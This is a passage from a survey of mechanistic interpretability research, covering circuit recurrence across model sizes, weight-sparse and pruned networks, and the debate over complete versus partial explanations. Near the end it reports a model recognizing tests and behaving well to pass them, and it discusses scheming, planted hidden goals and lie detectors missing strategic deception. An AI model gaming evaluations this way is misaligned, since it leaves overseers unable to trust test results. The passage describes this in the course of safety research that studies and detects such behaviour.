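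The models that could do the task used broadly the same method at every size, with inhibition and mover heads like those in GPT-2 Small. There were small differences. For example, the 160-million-parameter model did not use the heads for detecting repeated words that the larger models used. Someone who had explained that model would therefore have had a good idea of what to look for in one more than fifteen times its size.

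The number of parts in the circuits tended to rise with model size, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. A complete list of parts therefore gets longer in larger models, even when the task and the method stay the same. Larger models also have more heads and layers, so the circuit doesn't necessarily take up a larger share of the model. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that nearly all the models could learn, and they caution that harder tasks might allow a wider range of methods.

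### Languages as tasks that can be counted

Most of a language model's abilities are hard to count, but languages are an exception. Each language has its own words and grammar, but many concepts are common to several languages. A model could represent each shared concept once and use it for every language, or learn it separately for each.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found only 540 language-specific features among about two million dictionary entries for Llama 3.2 1B. The other entries were not necessarily shared by many languages, since an entry could fail the study's test for other reasons. Features shared by 9 to 15 languages were mostly in the early and middle layers, while those shared by 2 to 8 were mostly in the middle and late layers.

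Larger models seem to share more of their features between languages. Lindsey and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku shared a larger proportion of its features between languages than a smaller model did. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) compared the dictionary entries that best identified toxic text in different languages. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers of both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, and it was somewhat higher and more stable in the larger model.

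In these results, larger models shared more features than smaller ones, the opposite of what we would expect if models shared features mainly because they lacked room for separate ones. Similarly, the recurrent networks that Driscoll and colleagues trained still shared motifs when they were nearly ten times as large. A larger model may learn a concept in a more general form that works in any language, but a smaller model may also share less because it has learned some of the languages poorly.

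The trend with size is not consistent, however. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found three patterns of sharing in five models, which depended on the model family. In two Qwen models of different sizes, sharing rose steadily with depth in nearly the same way. Gemma's features were already so widely shared that a method designed to encourage sharing made its dictionary worse. Differences in training between families may therefore matter more than size.

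None of these comparisons varied the number of languages while keeping model size fixed. They show how much trained models share, but not whether learning a tenth language makes a model's processing of the first nine harder to interpret.

### Comparisons that keep the network the same size

Most scaling studies vary the size of the network and keep its training data roughly constant, but testing the effect of task count requires varying the number of tasks at a fixed network size.

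| Comparison | Network size | What the network learned from |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, toy networks | Varied | The same number of features |
| Madsen and colleagues | Varied | The same concept list, with varying amounts of text |
| Gao and colleagues | Varied | The same training setup |
| Hatua and colleagues | Varied | The same fictional authors, after different earlier training in Llama and GPT-2 |
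| Tigges and colleagues, across sizes | Varied | The same text |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, two pairs of networks | Fixed | About 1 million or 400 million images |
| Tigges and colleagues, during training | Fixed | More and more text |

Zimmermann and colleagues compared standard versions of two image models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B, with versions trained using CLIP. The standard versions learned to classify about a million photographs. The CLIP versions learned to match 400 million images with their captions, which probably requires recognizing a much wider range of things. On average, people found the units in the standard and CLIP versions about equally easy to predict.

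That average may hide two opposite changes. In both CLIP networks, units in later layers were clearly easier to predict than those in early layers, but this trend was much weaker in the standard versions. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on more images might make later layers easier to interpret and early layers harder. The CLIP networks also had a different training goal, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the extra variety was responsible.

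Tigges and colleagues followed each Pythia model through 300 billion tokens of training. The attention heads that copy names appeared after about 2 to 8 billion tokens, so most of what a model learned came later and had to fit into the same neurons. In the 160-million-parameter model, one of these heads abruptly stopped copying names after about 30 billion tokens, and other heads took over. The overall method for identifying indirect objects stayed the same, so an explanation of it would have remained correct while the model learned many other things, but a list of the heads involved would have gone out of date.

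This is the closest any of these studies comes to adding tasks to a language model of fixed size, but nobody counted the abilities the model gained, and longer training can rearrange a network for other reasons. For a cleaner test, researchers could train models of the same size on one, two, four or eight languages, with the same amount of text for each language, and compare how the models represent the first language.

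## Attempts to make networks narrower or sparser

Researchers have cut general networks down to a few tasks. If learning many tasks entangles a network, this should leave a simpler one. They have also trained networks in which most connections or most neurons are switched off. If such training can separate the tasks without harming performance, the tasks never needed to share parts.

### A task that networks learned only alongside its parts

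*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) shows that training a model on one task from the start, the obvious way to make it narrow, can fail. The paper uses an artificial problem called compositional multitask sparse parity, in which the input is a string of bits. Some are control bits, each of which points to its own small set of task bits. When one control bit is on, the network has to answer 1 if that bit's set contains an odd number of 1s and 0 if the number is even. When several are on, it has to count the 1s in all their sets together.

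For example, suppose the task bits are 1, 1, 0, 1. The first control bit points to the first two, and the second control bit points to the last two.

| Control bits | Task bits to count | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 |

The last row is a composite subtask, and the other two are its parts. A network that has already computed the answers to the parts, 0 and 1, can combine them without using the task bits again.

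The main experiment used 64 task bits and four simple subtasks, each with its own four bits, so the composite subtask depended on 16 bits. The networks had two hidden layers of 128 neurons. When trained on all five subtasks in equal proportion, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite one within two billion examples, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. When trained on the composite subtask alone, none of the 40 learned it within two billion examples, even though they saw five times as many composite examples.

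This is probably because parity gets much harder to learn as the number of bits grows, and having the parts reduces a 16-bit problem to a 4-bit one. Networks with one hidden layer have no later layer to combine the parts, and they learned the composite subtask more slowly and less often (19 of 40). Widening that layer to match the deeper networks' total number of weights didn't help. But even these shallow networks learned faster with the parts than without them, which this explanation doesn't account for.

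Park saw something similar with the tasks about cities, where networks didn't learn to decide whether two line segments cross unless they also learned another task. Michaud and colleagues call their own problem contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text. Still, where networks learn a task only alongside others, there may be no purely narrow model to compare with the general one.

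### Cutting out one family of subtasks

The alternative is to train a general network and then remove the unneeded parts. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of subtasks, each with three simple subtasks and their composite. Every simple subtask had its own three task bits, so answers in one family were no use in the other.

They ablated each neuron to measure how much the error on the first family's composite subtask changed, and deleted the neurons with the smallest effect first. They then retrained the network on that subtask for 1,000 steps. That is too few steps to learn the subtask from scratch, so if accuracy recovered, some of the original mechanism must have survived.

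The researchers deleted as many neurons as they could while still being able to restore 98% accuracy on the first family's composite subtask. In many networks, they could then also restore some accuracy on the second family's composite subtask, and some neurons mattered for most of the subtasks in both families. In other networks, the same procedure permanently removed the second family of subtasks. The outcome depended heavily on the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Other networks of the same design did the same tasks with less entanglement, so neither the tasks nor the size of the network made the entanglement unavoidable.

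The researchers then tried a group-sparsity penalty, which adds the following quantity to the training error:

λ Σ_g √(Σᵢ θᵢ²)

The inner sum covers all the weights θᵢ into and out of one neuron, the outer sum covers all the neurons, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because of the square root, the pressure on a neuron stays the same as its weights shrink. The weights of a neuron that contributes little therefore go all the way to zero, when many might otherwise have stayed small but nonzero. The researchers trained the network on the first family's composite subtask with this penalty for 10,000 steps. They could then delete more neurons than before without losing that subtask, and they could not recover the second family at any level of pruning.

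So a network can perform one family of tasks without using components that also serve the other. This doesn't show that it can perform both families and keep their components separate, because the penalized training included only the first family. The penalty may also not be the only cause of the result, since training a network on one task tends to erase its ability to do others.

### Narrowing networks for digits and for Python

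Michaud and colleagues also tried to make narrow versions of more ordinary networks. They started with a network that had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons and classified handwritten digits with 98.7% accuracy, and they wanted a small network that classified only even digits. They compared pruning the large network with training a small one from scratch and with distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate the large one's output probabilities. For a given number of neurons, pruning needed fewer training examples to reach 97% accuracy. It also worked with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, where the other methods could not reliably reach 97%.

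The language-model test used Llama-3.2-1B, with predicting Python code as the narrow task. Deleting even a small share of the model's neurons raised its error quickly, but further training on Python brought the error back down. Reaching a given error at a given size took much less data this way than by training from scratch or distilling a larger Llama model.

However, the choice of which parts to delete made little difference after retraining. In one comparison, the researchers deleted half of the neurons and a fifth of the residual-stream dimensions, chosen either by estimated importance for Python or at random. After 5,365 steps of retraining, the model pruned by importance had recovered the original loss of about 1.3, and the randomly pruned one had a loss of 1.301. They conclude that the model doesn't keep Python in a separate set of neurons.

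The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. The estimated importance of residual dimensions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the measured effect of removing them (compared with 0.80 for neurons), so part of the supposedly targeted pruning was close to random. Retraining may also have rebuilt what pruning destroyed. The researchers did not test what else the pruned digit and Python networks could still do, so we don't know how narrow the networks had become or whether they were easier to explain.

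### Equally good networks with very different neurons

Some earlier work kept the task fixed and tried to change the neurons. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) randomly compressed 512 sparse features into 64 numbers and trained networks to recover the features. The hidden layer could be any size. With 1,024 hidden neurons, networks trained at different learning rates reached the same error but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In one of them, 503 of the 512 features each had exactly one monosemantic neuron.

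Jermyn and colleagues noticed that the monosemantic neurons had negative offsets, which keep a neuron off unless its input is strong. When they started every neuron with a negative offset, training found a mostly monosemantic solution at every learning rate they tried. On a harder task, computing absolute values, starting with negative offsets did not always produce a mostly monosemantic network. The more monosemantic networks had lower error on that task.

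Wider layers had more monosemantic neurons but took more compute. Networks initialized with negative offsets did slightly worse than the others with 256 to 512 neurons, which is no more than the number of features, and slightly better with more than 512. This is consistent with the capacity limits, but it also shows that a network with more neurons than features can end up polysemantic just because of its training settings.

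Jermyn and colleagues hoped to reduce the computing that wide layers need by fixing a random selection of connections at zero. The error rose so much that ordinary layers did better for the same amount of computing.

### Language models with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix after every training step and set the rest to zero, so training determined which connections remained. The share they kept usually fell gradually over the first half of training, ending at about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. Having so few connections per neuron makes it harder for a model to spread one concept over many neurons.

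The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task with every other part frozen at its average activation. The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in a dense model (one with no weights forced to zero) that predicted code equally well.

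The circuit for closing a string with the right type of quotation mark needs only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either type, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to locate the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. These neurons and attention channels have 41 connections in total, so 32 of them presumably serve other behaviours. Some nodes respond to only one thing throughout the training text, but others don't.

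Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The researchers predicted from this explanation that a very long list would dilute the average and cause the model to make a mistake. The model did make the mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. A confirmed prediction like this one, or a repair like the one Merullo and colleagues made to GPT-2 Medium, is better evidence for an explanation than the size of the circuit.

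Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed width made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller and predictions better. However, on harder tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes that also did other things. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a problem Barez and colleagues still list in their 2026 survey.

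### Whether the small circuits are the real ones

A search for the smallest set of parts that can do a task may find a set that works differently from the full model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained weight-sparse models on simple stories and tested this with a nonsense task, in which the right answer was "is" after a sentence with a male name and "when" after one with a female name. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", required about 10 nodes.

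In another test, the pronoun had to match the gender of the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name, where a shortcut also works: picking the opposite of the second name's gender. When both names had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many of the circuits gave it almost none because they relied on the shortcut, which the full model wasn't using.

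One cause is a normalization step that rescales activations to a standard size. When most nodes are gone, it amplifies the few that remain. Drori got much larger circuits after holding the rescaling fixed. Drori had also set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average values, which gives smaller and possibly less faithful circuits. These results are evidence against the search method, not against sparse training itself. With the original method, Drori found smaller circuits in sparse models than in dense ones on two of three tasks, and a less consistent reduction on the third.

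In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examine individual weights instead of searching for circuits. They remove one weight, find where in ordinary text the model's predictions change, and ask a language model to write a short program that identifies those places. For one weight, the program only checks for the words "import" and "from". A weight passes if, on new text, restoring it only where the program indicates undoes at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undoes no more than 25%. Because the text isn't limited to one task, a weight that does several unrelated jobs will usually fail.

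About 15% of the nonzero weights sampled in a model from Gao and colleagues passed reliably. In a pair of networks with the same architecture, 9.6% passed reliably in the sparse one and 1.5% in the dense one. The sparse network has only about 2% as many nonzero weights, so if the sample is typical, the dense one has roughly fifty times as many weights left to explain.

Most nonzero weights in the sparse models still failed. Some may have failed only because the programs mostly check a few neighbouring tokens and can't express a meaning such as "refers to a person". If a weight passes, the test shows when that weight matters but not what it computes.

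### Removing weights after training

Training a dense network and deleting weights afterwards would take much less compute. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) did this to an image classifier and then retrained it. For each of 100 classes, such as American alligator, Zhang found a small set of nodes that reproduced the model's yes-or-no decision about that class. If we treat each class as a task, we can use the results to check whether deleting weights separates tasks.

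| | Original | 70% of weights removed | 90% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity of the weights | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Average circuit size, share of nodes | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Nodes common to nearly all circuits, relative to circuit size | 0.177 | 0.184 | 0.197 |

Modularity measures how much more cleanly the connections divide into groups than they would if the weights were shuffled. Modularity rose a lot, but the circuits became slightly larger and no more separate. They contained three to nine times fewer weights, but only because the whole network had fewer.

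The same arithmetic may explain part of the 16-fold reduction that Gao and colleagues report, since they count connections, but it can't easily explain Drori's replication, which counted nodes. Zhang suggests that a network trained under a sparsity constraint can organize its computation to suit the constraint, while pruning only removes parts of a computation the network has already learned. Nobody has yet compared sparse training and pruning in the same architecture.

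### Few active neurons instead of few connections

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited neuron activity instead of the weights. They trained a small language model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, and let only the 8 most active pass on a signal for each token. They scored 100 neurons by how accurately a language model's descriptions predicted their activations, with 50% expected from guessing. The average was 87% for the sparse model, 61% for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well, and 67% for an ordinary model of the same width. Most of the improvement therefore came from limiting activity, not from the extra width. However, the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as an ordinary one to predict text equally well.

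Korznikov and colleagues used the same model to observe how features combine when a layer has fewer neurons. They trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. About 150 of the sparse neurons accounted for 80% of what a typical neuron in the smaller layer responded to. One neuron in the smaller layer responded to body parts, expressions of time and two other unrelated patterns.

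This looks like crowding in a model of real text, but the smaller layer also had no limit on how many neurons could be active. The ordinary full-width model scored only 67%, so the lack of a limit could explain much of the mixing.

Korznikov and colleagues also found that pairs of sparse neurons that were often active together used more similar sets of neurons in the smaller layer than pairs that rarely were. The toy models of superposition suggest the opposite, that features share space mainly when they don't occur together. But the comparison averages the smaller layer's activity over all the inputs that activate a given sparse neuron, so two sparse neurons that respond to the same inputs will get similar averages however the layer represents them.

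### Habit or necessity

In the parity networks and the toy networks with 1,024 neurons, changing the random seed or learning rate altered how mixed the neurons were without reducing performance. Training therefore produces some entanglement that the tasks don't require. Turner and Barak's recurrent networks also suggest this, since they kept separate attractors or shared ones depending on their earlier training.

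These were small networks with spare capacity, and in language models separation has always had drawbacks. Weight-sparse models predict text less well than dense models of the same width, limiting active neurons requires wider layers, and pruning a model to one task deliberately sacrifices the others. Sparse models also need extra computing, partly because current chips multiply whole blocks of numbers at once and gain almost nothing from scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues expect better software and training methods to reduce this extra computing but not eliminate it, even on special hardware.

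None of the sparse-training experiments varied the number of tasks, so they can't show whether the extra computing power that sparsity requires grows with that number. A weight-sparse model of Python might need 100 times the computing power of a dense one because Python involves many skills, or a model that only closed quotation marks might need nearly as large an increase.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes two ways to avoid the extra compute needed to train sparse models: developing more efficient training methods and extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt at extraction by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model,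 which then became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar edit to a different signal had a weaker effect.

They also propose training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception. The dense model would keep all its abilities, but the explanation would cover only those behaviours. The less the rest of the dense model affects them, the more the explanation could be trusted.

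## Arguments over extrapolating from narrow models to general ones

Researchers have worked out how small transformers add, how a weight-sparse model closes a quotation mark and how GPT-2 Small identifies an indirect object. Whether these results imply that the same methods, with more effort, will eventually explain a large language model depends on what each explanation covers.

### Three things an explanation can cover

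An explanation might cover:

- a whole narrow model, such as a network that adds two numbers modulo 97 and has only 9,409 possible inputs
- a general model on a narrow set of inputs, such as GPT-2 Small completing sentences about who gave what to whom
- a general model's whole behaviour

Nobody has explained the whole behaviour of a large language model. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes current research as limited to toy models and small fragments of larger networks. Published circuits for language models cover narrow sets of inputs, and combining many of them might not explain the whole model.

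Findings from narrow models might not apply to general ones, partly because an explanation can be right for every input in a narrow set and wrong for all others. The network that stores the flags "x is 0" and "y is 0" in a single number h does so by adding 1 to h when x is 0 and subtracting 1 when y is 0. An investigator who studies only inputs where y isn't 0 will find that h is 1 when x is 0 and 0 otherwise, and will conclude that h means "x is 0". That conclusion is right for all 9,312 pairs in the study and wrong for all 97 other pairs.

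Some interpretability researchers would rather train a small model on a narrow task than study a large model on narrow inputs, because the large model may have other circuits that overlap with the one under study but become active only on different inputs. With a small model, researchers can check everything it does. But small models often have spare capacity and may not use superposition at all, so a correct explanation of one may be little help in understanding larger models.

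### Parts that recur in larger models

Neel Nanda, who now runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued for starting small in an early interview on the podcast AXRP. He said it is very hard to make progress on a complex system without first understanding some part of it well enough to build on.

Nanda's main evidence was the induction head, an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever came next. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Alvarez", an induction head will suggest "Alvarez" the next time "Mrs" appears. Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic found these heads in two-layer models with only attention layers, and then in every transformer they examined, up to about 13 billion parameters. Nanda still said that how well findings from small models hold at larger scales was an open empirical question.

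The two-layer models were small but not narrow, since they learned to predict ordinary text, as larger language models do. Induction heads therefore show that a part can recur in larger models, but they don't show that an explanation of a network that only adds numbers will apply to a language model.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that none of the exciting results in mechanistic interpretability have held up over time. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives induction heads as a counterexample, because their discovery led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers.

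Researchers who claim that a circuit recurs also have to decide what makes two circuits the same. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five ways circuits might match: they might perform the same function, emerge at the same point in training, occupy similar layers, connect to other parts of the model in similar ways, or lie in similar regions of weight space.

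Trott tested two of these, timing and position, on heads that attend to the previous token, which induction heads rely on. The test used four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds per size. For every head, Trott measured the average share of attention that went from each token to the one before it.

Strong previous-token heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, at all four sizes. A single curve based on training step alone accounted for 95% of the variation in the highest score across all the models. The heads' positions varied much more. Someone who had studied one Pythia model would therefore know what to look for in another and when it should appear, but not exactly where. Trott measured only where the heads attended, so the results don't show what the heads contribute to the models' predictions.

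*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) uses circuits from smaller language models to predict circuits in larger ones. For subtraction in three pairs of Llama 3 models, the predicted circuits were about as faithful as circuits extracted directly from the larger model. The indirect-object circuit also transferred from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Medium. But all these models learned from broad collections of text, so the models in each pair differ much more in size than in the number of tasks they learned.

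Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, makes the more modest argument in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that studying small models rigorously might reveal recurring motifs. Researchers could use these motifs to make their methods more efficient, and would then learn from a fully interpretable GPT-1 how to build an interpretable GPT-2. Olah's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) similarly puts foundational problems such as superposition before scaling.

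On this view, no single method has to work at every scale, as long as each success makes the next one easier. However, an interpretable GPT-1 was still a goal when Gao wrote. Gao also acknowledged that randomly chosen neurons in the sparse models were generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits the team had isolated.

### Objections to toy problems

Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, has criticized the field for relying on toy problems and hand-picked tasks. In an interview with AXRP (2023), he described interpretability mainly as a way to find and fix bugs in models. By that standard, explaining how a network adds numbers is of little use unless it helps find faults in models that people rely on.

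The choice of tasks can also make a method look more powerful than it is. A person can write down a few candidate algorithms for modular addition or bracket matching and look for them in the network, but nobody can write down an algorithm for judging whether an apology is sincere. A method that depends on guessing the algorithm first could therefore succeed on every toy task and still fail on most of what a language model does.

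Defenders reply that toy problems take few resources and let researchers study one difficulty at a time, and that researchers can discard any method that doesn't scale. Casper agrees that basic discoveries are useful and often benefit engineers indirectly. Gao responds to the worry about guessing by saying that sparse training lets researchers start with few preconceptions about what they will find.

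*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), in which Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explained why it had stopped aiming for complete explanations, raises a separate worry about small models. The team holds projects on toy models, and even on GPT-2 Small, to a higher standard than projects on current models, because researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that won't generalize.

Gao points out that future AI systems will probably differ greatly from current models too, so researchers need knowledge that applies beyond today's models. The DeepMind team expects that if dangerous systems arrive soon, they will resemble current language models. It also notes that a few topics, including superposition, have stayed relevant for years and across architectures. Here the two sides disagree mainly about how soon dangerous systems will arrive and how much they will resemble today's.

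### Simplified models that fail on new inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether a simplified version of a network still matches the original when the inputs change. They trained two-layer transformers to close brackets in the right order, using 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The first layer computed how deeply nested each position was, and the second used this to find the most recent unclosed bracket.

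An attention head computes a list of numbers, called a query, for the current position and another list, called a key, for every position it could attend to. It attends most strongly where the key and query match best. To understand a head, researchers often look only at the few directions that account for most of the variation in its keys and queries. Friedman and colleagues removed all the other directions from the second layer's head and compared the simplified network's answers with the original's.

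With only four directions left, the simplified version gave the same answer as the original network almost 100% of the time on bracket patterns that had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. Someone who relied on the simplified version would have underestimated what the original network could do.

A different simplification, which forced the head to attend only to the best-matching position instead of spreading its attention, had the opposite problem. It matched the original closely on both old and new patterns, but did slightly better than the original on sentences with deeper nesting than the network had seen in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time. An explanation can therefore match a network's behavior on one kind of unfamiliar input but not on another.

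The researchers then trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions, and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified networks matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. This gap was larger for closing brackets and repeated names, which require attending to exactly the right place, than for spaces and keywords. Simplifying one head that seemed to be an induction head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. There was no noticeable gap on more deeply nested Java.

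These networks were fairly narrow, so the failures came from studying too few kinds of input, not from the number of tasks. A general model handles many more kinds of input, and researchers can therefore miss more of them. But a simplified network differs from a person's explanation. Someone who had inferred the rule "close the most recent open bracket" would have correctly predicted the network's success on new patterns, but not its mistakes on very deep nesting.

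More recent tests on language models have found similar failures. The circuits that Rai and colleagues extracted using one variant of a task often failed on another, and some of the circuits that Drori extracted from weight-sparse models used a shortcut that the full model didn't. Rai and colleagues also warn that if a model uses a mechanism on only a few examples, averaging over the whole dataset may recover only part of it.

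Some newer methods explain a model's behavior on one prompt at a time. They replace the model with a more readable one, in which components called transcoders imitate the original's MLP layers using sparse features. The replacement's output on that prompt matches the original's exactly because, as Shi and colleagues explain, it includes error terms that make up for whatever the transcoders miss. The replacement also copies the original's attention patterns without explaining them. The match is therefore guaranteed and isn't evidence that the explanation is right.

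*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) treats an explanation based on matching outputs as a hypothesis until researchers intervene on the model, because matching outputs can't show which mechanism the model uses. For example, researchers could alter an internal state that they think represents Texas and check whether the output changes as predicted.

### How many interactions there are to check

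Even reliable explanations of many narrow behaviours wouldn't necessarily explain a whole model, because the behaviours might affect one another. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes five principles for building local findings into cumulative knowledge of a model's mechanisms.

A rough calculation shows how large that job could be. Suppose a model performs T tasks, each task needs its own explanation, and any two tasks might interact. The number of checks is then

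T + T(T − 1)/2

| Tasks | Explanations | Pairs | Total checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | 5,050 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 499,500 | 500,500 |

According to Gao, a day's work is often enough to understand one circuit in a weight-sparse model. If each task or pair of tasks took a day and a year had 250 working days, explaining 1,000 tasks separately would take four person-years, while checking every pair would take about 2,000.

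Shared parts could greatly reduce this work. If the 1,000 tasks fall into 50 families of 20, and tasks share parts and interact only within their family, each family needs 20 explanations and 190 checks of pairs. The total is 10,500 explanations and checks, or 42 person-years.

But researchers would have to justify ignoring the other 490,000 pairs. If they tested 300 of these at random and found no interactions, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the 490,000 interact, which would still allow for thousands of interacting pairs.

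Researchers also can't assume that tasks with different mechanisms use different parts of the network. Rai and colleagues found seven pairs of task variants in which neither variant's circuit worked on the other. The circuits in these pairs still had a median overlap of 0.45, while chance would produce about 0.03 for circuits of that size. These were variants of the same task, so the overlap between unrelated tasks is probably lower.

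The number of checks also depends on what researchers check. Checking every pair of 1,000 tasks takes about 500,000 checks. If each task involved three separate mechanisms, checking every pair of mechanisms instead would take about 4.5 million. Checking every group of three tasks as well as every pair would add about 166 million checks to the original 500,000.

Automation could make numbers like these manageable. In the AXRP interview, Nanda thought people were most likely to fully understand a frontier model if AI systems did much of the work. But each automated check would need to be able to expose a wrong explanation, and the bracket experiments show that agreement on familiar inputs isn't enough.

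### Aiming for complete or partial explanations

Nanda no longer expects a complete explanation. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, Nanda hoped that interpretability could be one useful safety technique among several. Wiblin suggests in his summary that identifying 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time should be a real help if other methods cover the rest. Nanda also said that probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a property from a model's activations, had proved surprisingly useful.

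The DeepMind team gives several reasons for this change:

- Sparse autoencoders still leave large errors when they reconstruct activations.
- Models often compensate when researchers switch off a part, which makes ablations hard to interpret.
- Models increasingly use tools and work over many steps, so there is more computation to explain.
- Models designed to be interpretable show no sign of becoming cheap enough to compete with the best ordinary ones.

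The team also argues that partial explanations have already been useful. When Anthropic tested its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with recognizing tests. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. This corrected the misleading test, although the researchers did not know in any detail how the model recognized it.

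Gao's case for complete understanding begins with questions that behaviour alone can't settle, such as whether a model is scheming. Missing a random tenth of a model's concepts might do little harm, but the main weakness of a 90% target is that it offers little protection if the missing tenth includes the concepts involved in deception.

Gao argues that progress towards a complete explanation can be measured. The 2022 explanation of how GPT-2 Small identifies indirect objects involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the MLP layers. Sparse models need only about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of similar complexity. But every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests Gao's team can devise, so researchers have to start with weaker tests and gradually make them stricter.

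A commenter on Gao's post replied that no person could hold all the detail in a large model. Letting people look up what they need for a particular question wouldn't solve this, the commenter argued, because a fully reliable answer would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere else in the model. The commenter added that if the aim is only to give more reliable answers than other methods, the approach is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one. Gao's post concedes that full understanding may be impossible but argues that the potential benefit is large enough to justify trying. The commenter agreed that much of this work is more likely than pragmatic work to apply to very different future systems.

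OpenAI calls its research on sparse models "a very ambitious bet" and says it is still far from explaining its most powerful models. Barez and colleagues consider detailed analysis of the largest models expensive and sometimes intractable. They also think models designed to be interpretable blur the distinction between ambitious and practical approaches, because they pursue the ambitious goal through a practical change in how engineers build models. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that both approaches get something important right but also miss something.

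Researchers who aim for partial explanations still have to extrapolate. The DeepMind team judges its methods on "proxy tasks", problems in current models that resemble the ones it expects in future models. In one such task, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other researchers to find it. Success shows that a method can uncover a deliberately planted goal, but goals that arise by themselves may be harder to find. Proxy tasks can also mislead in other ways. In the DeepMind team's example, a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly states its intention to lie could pass every test and still miss strategic deception.
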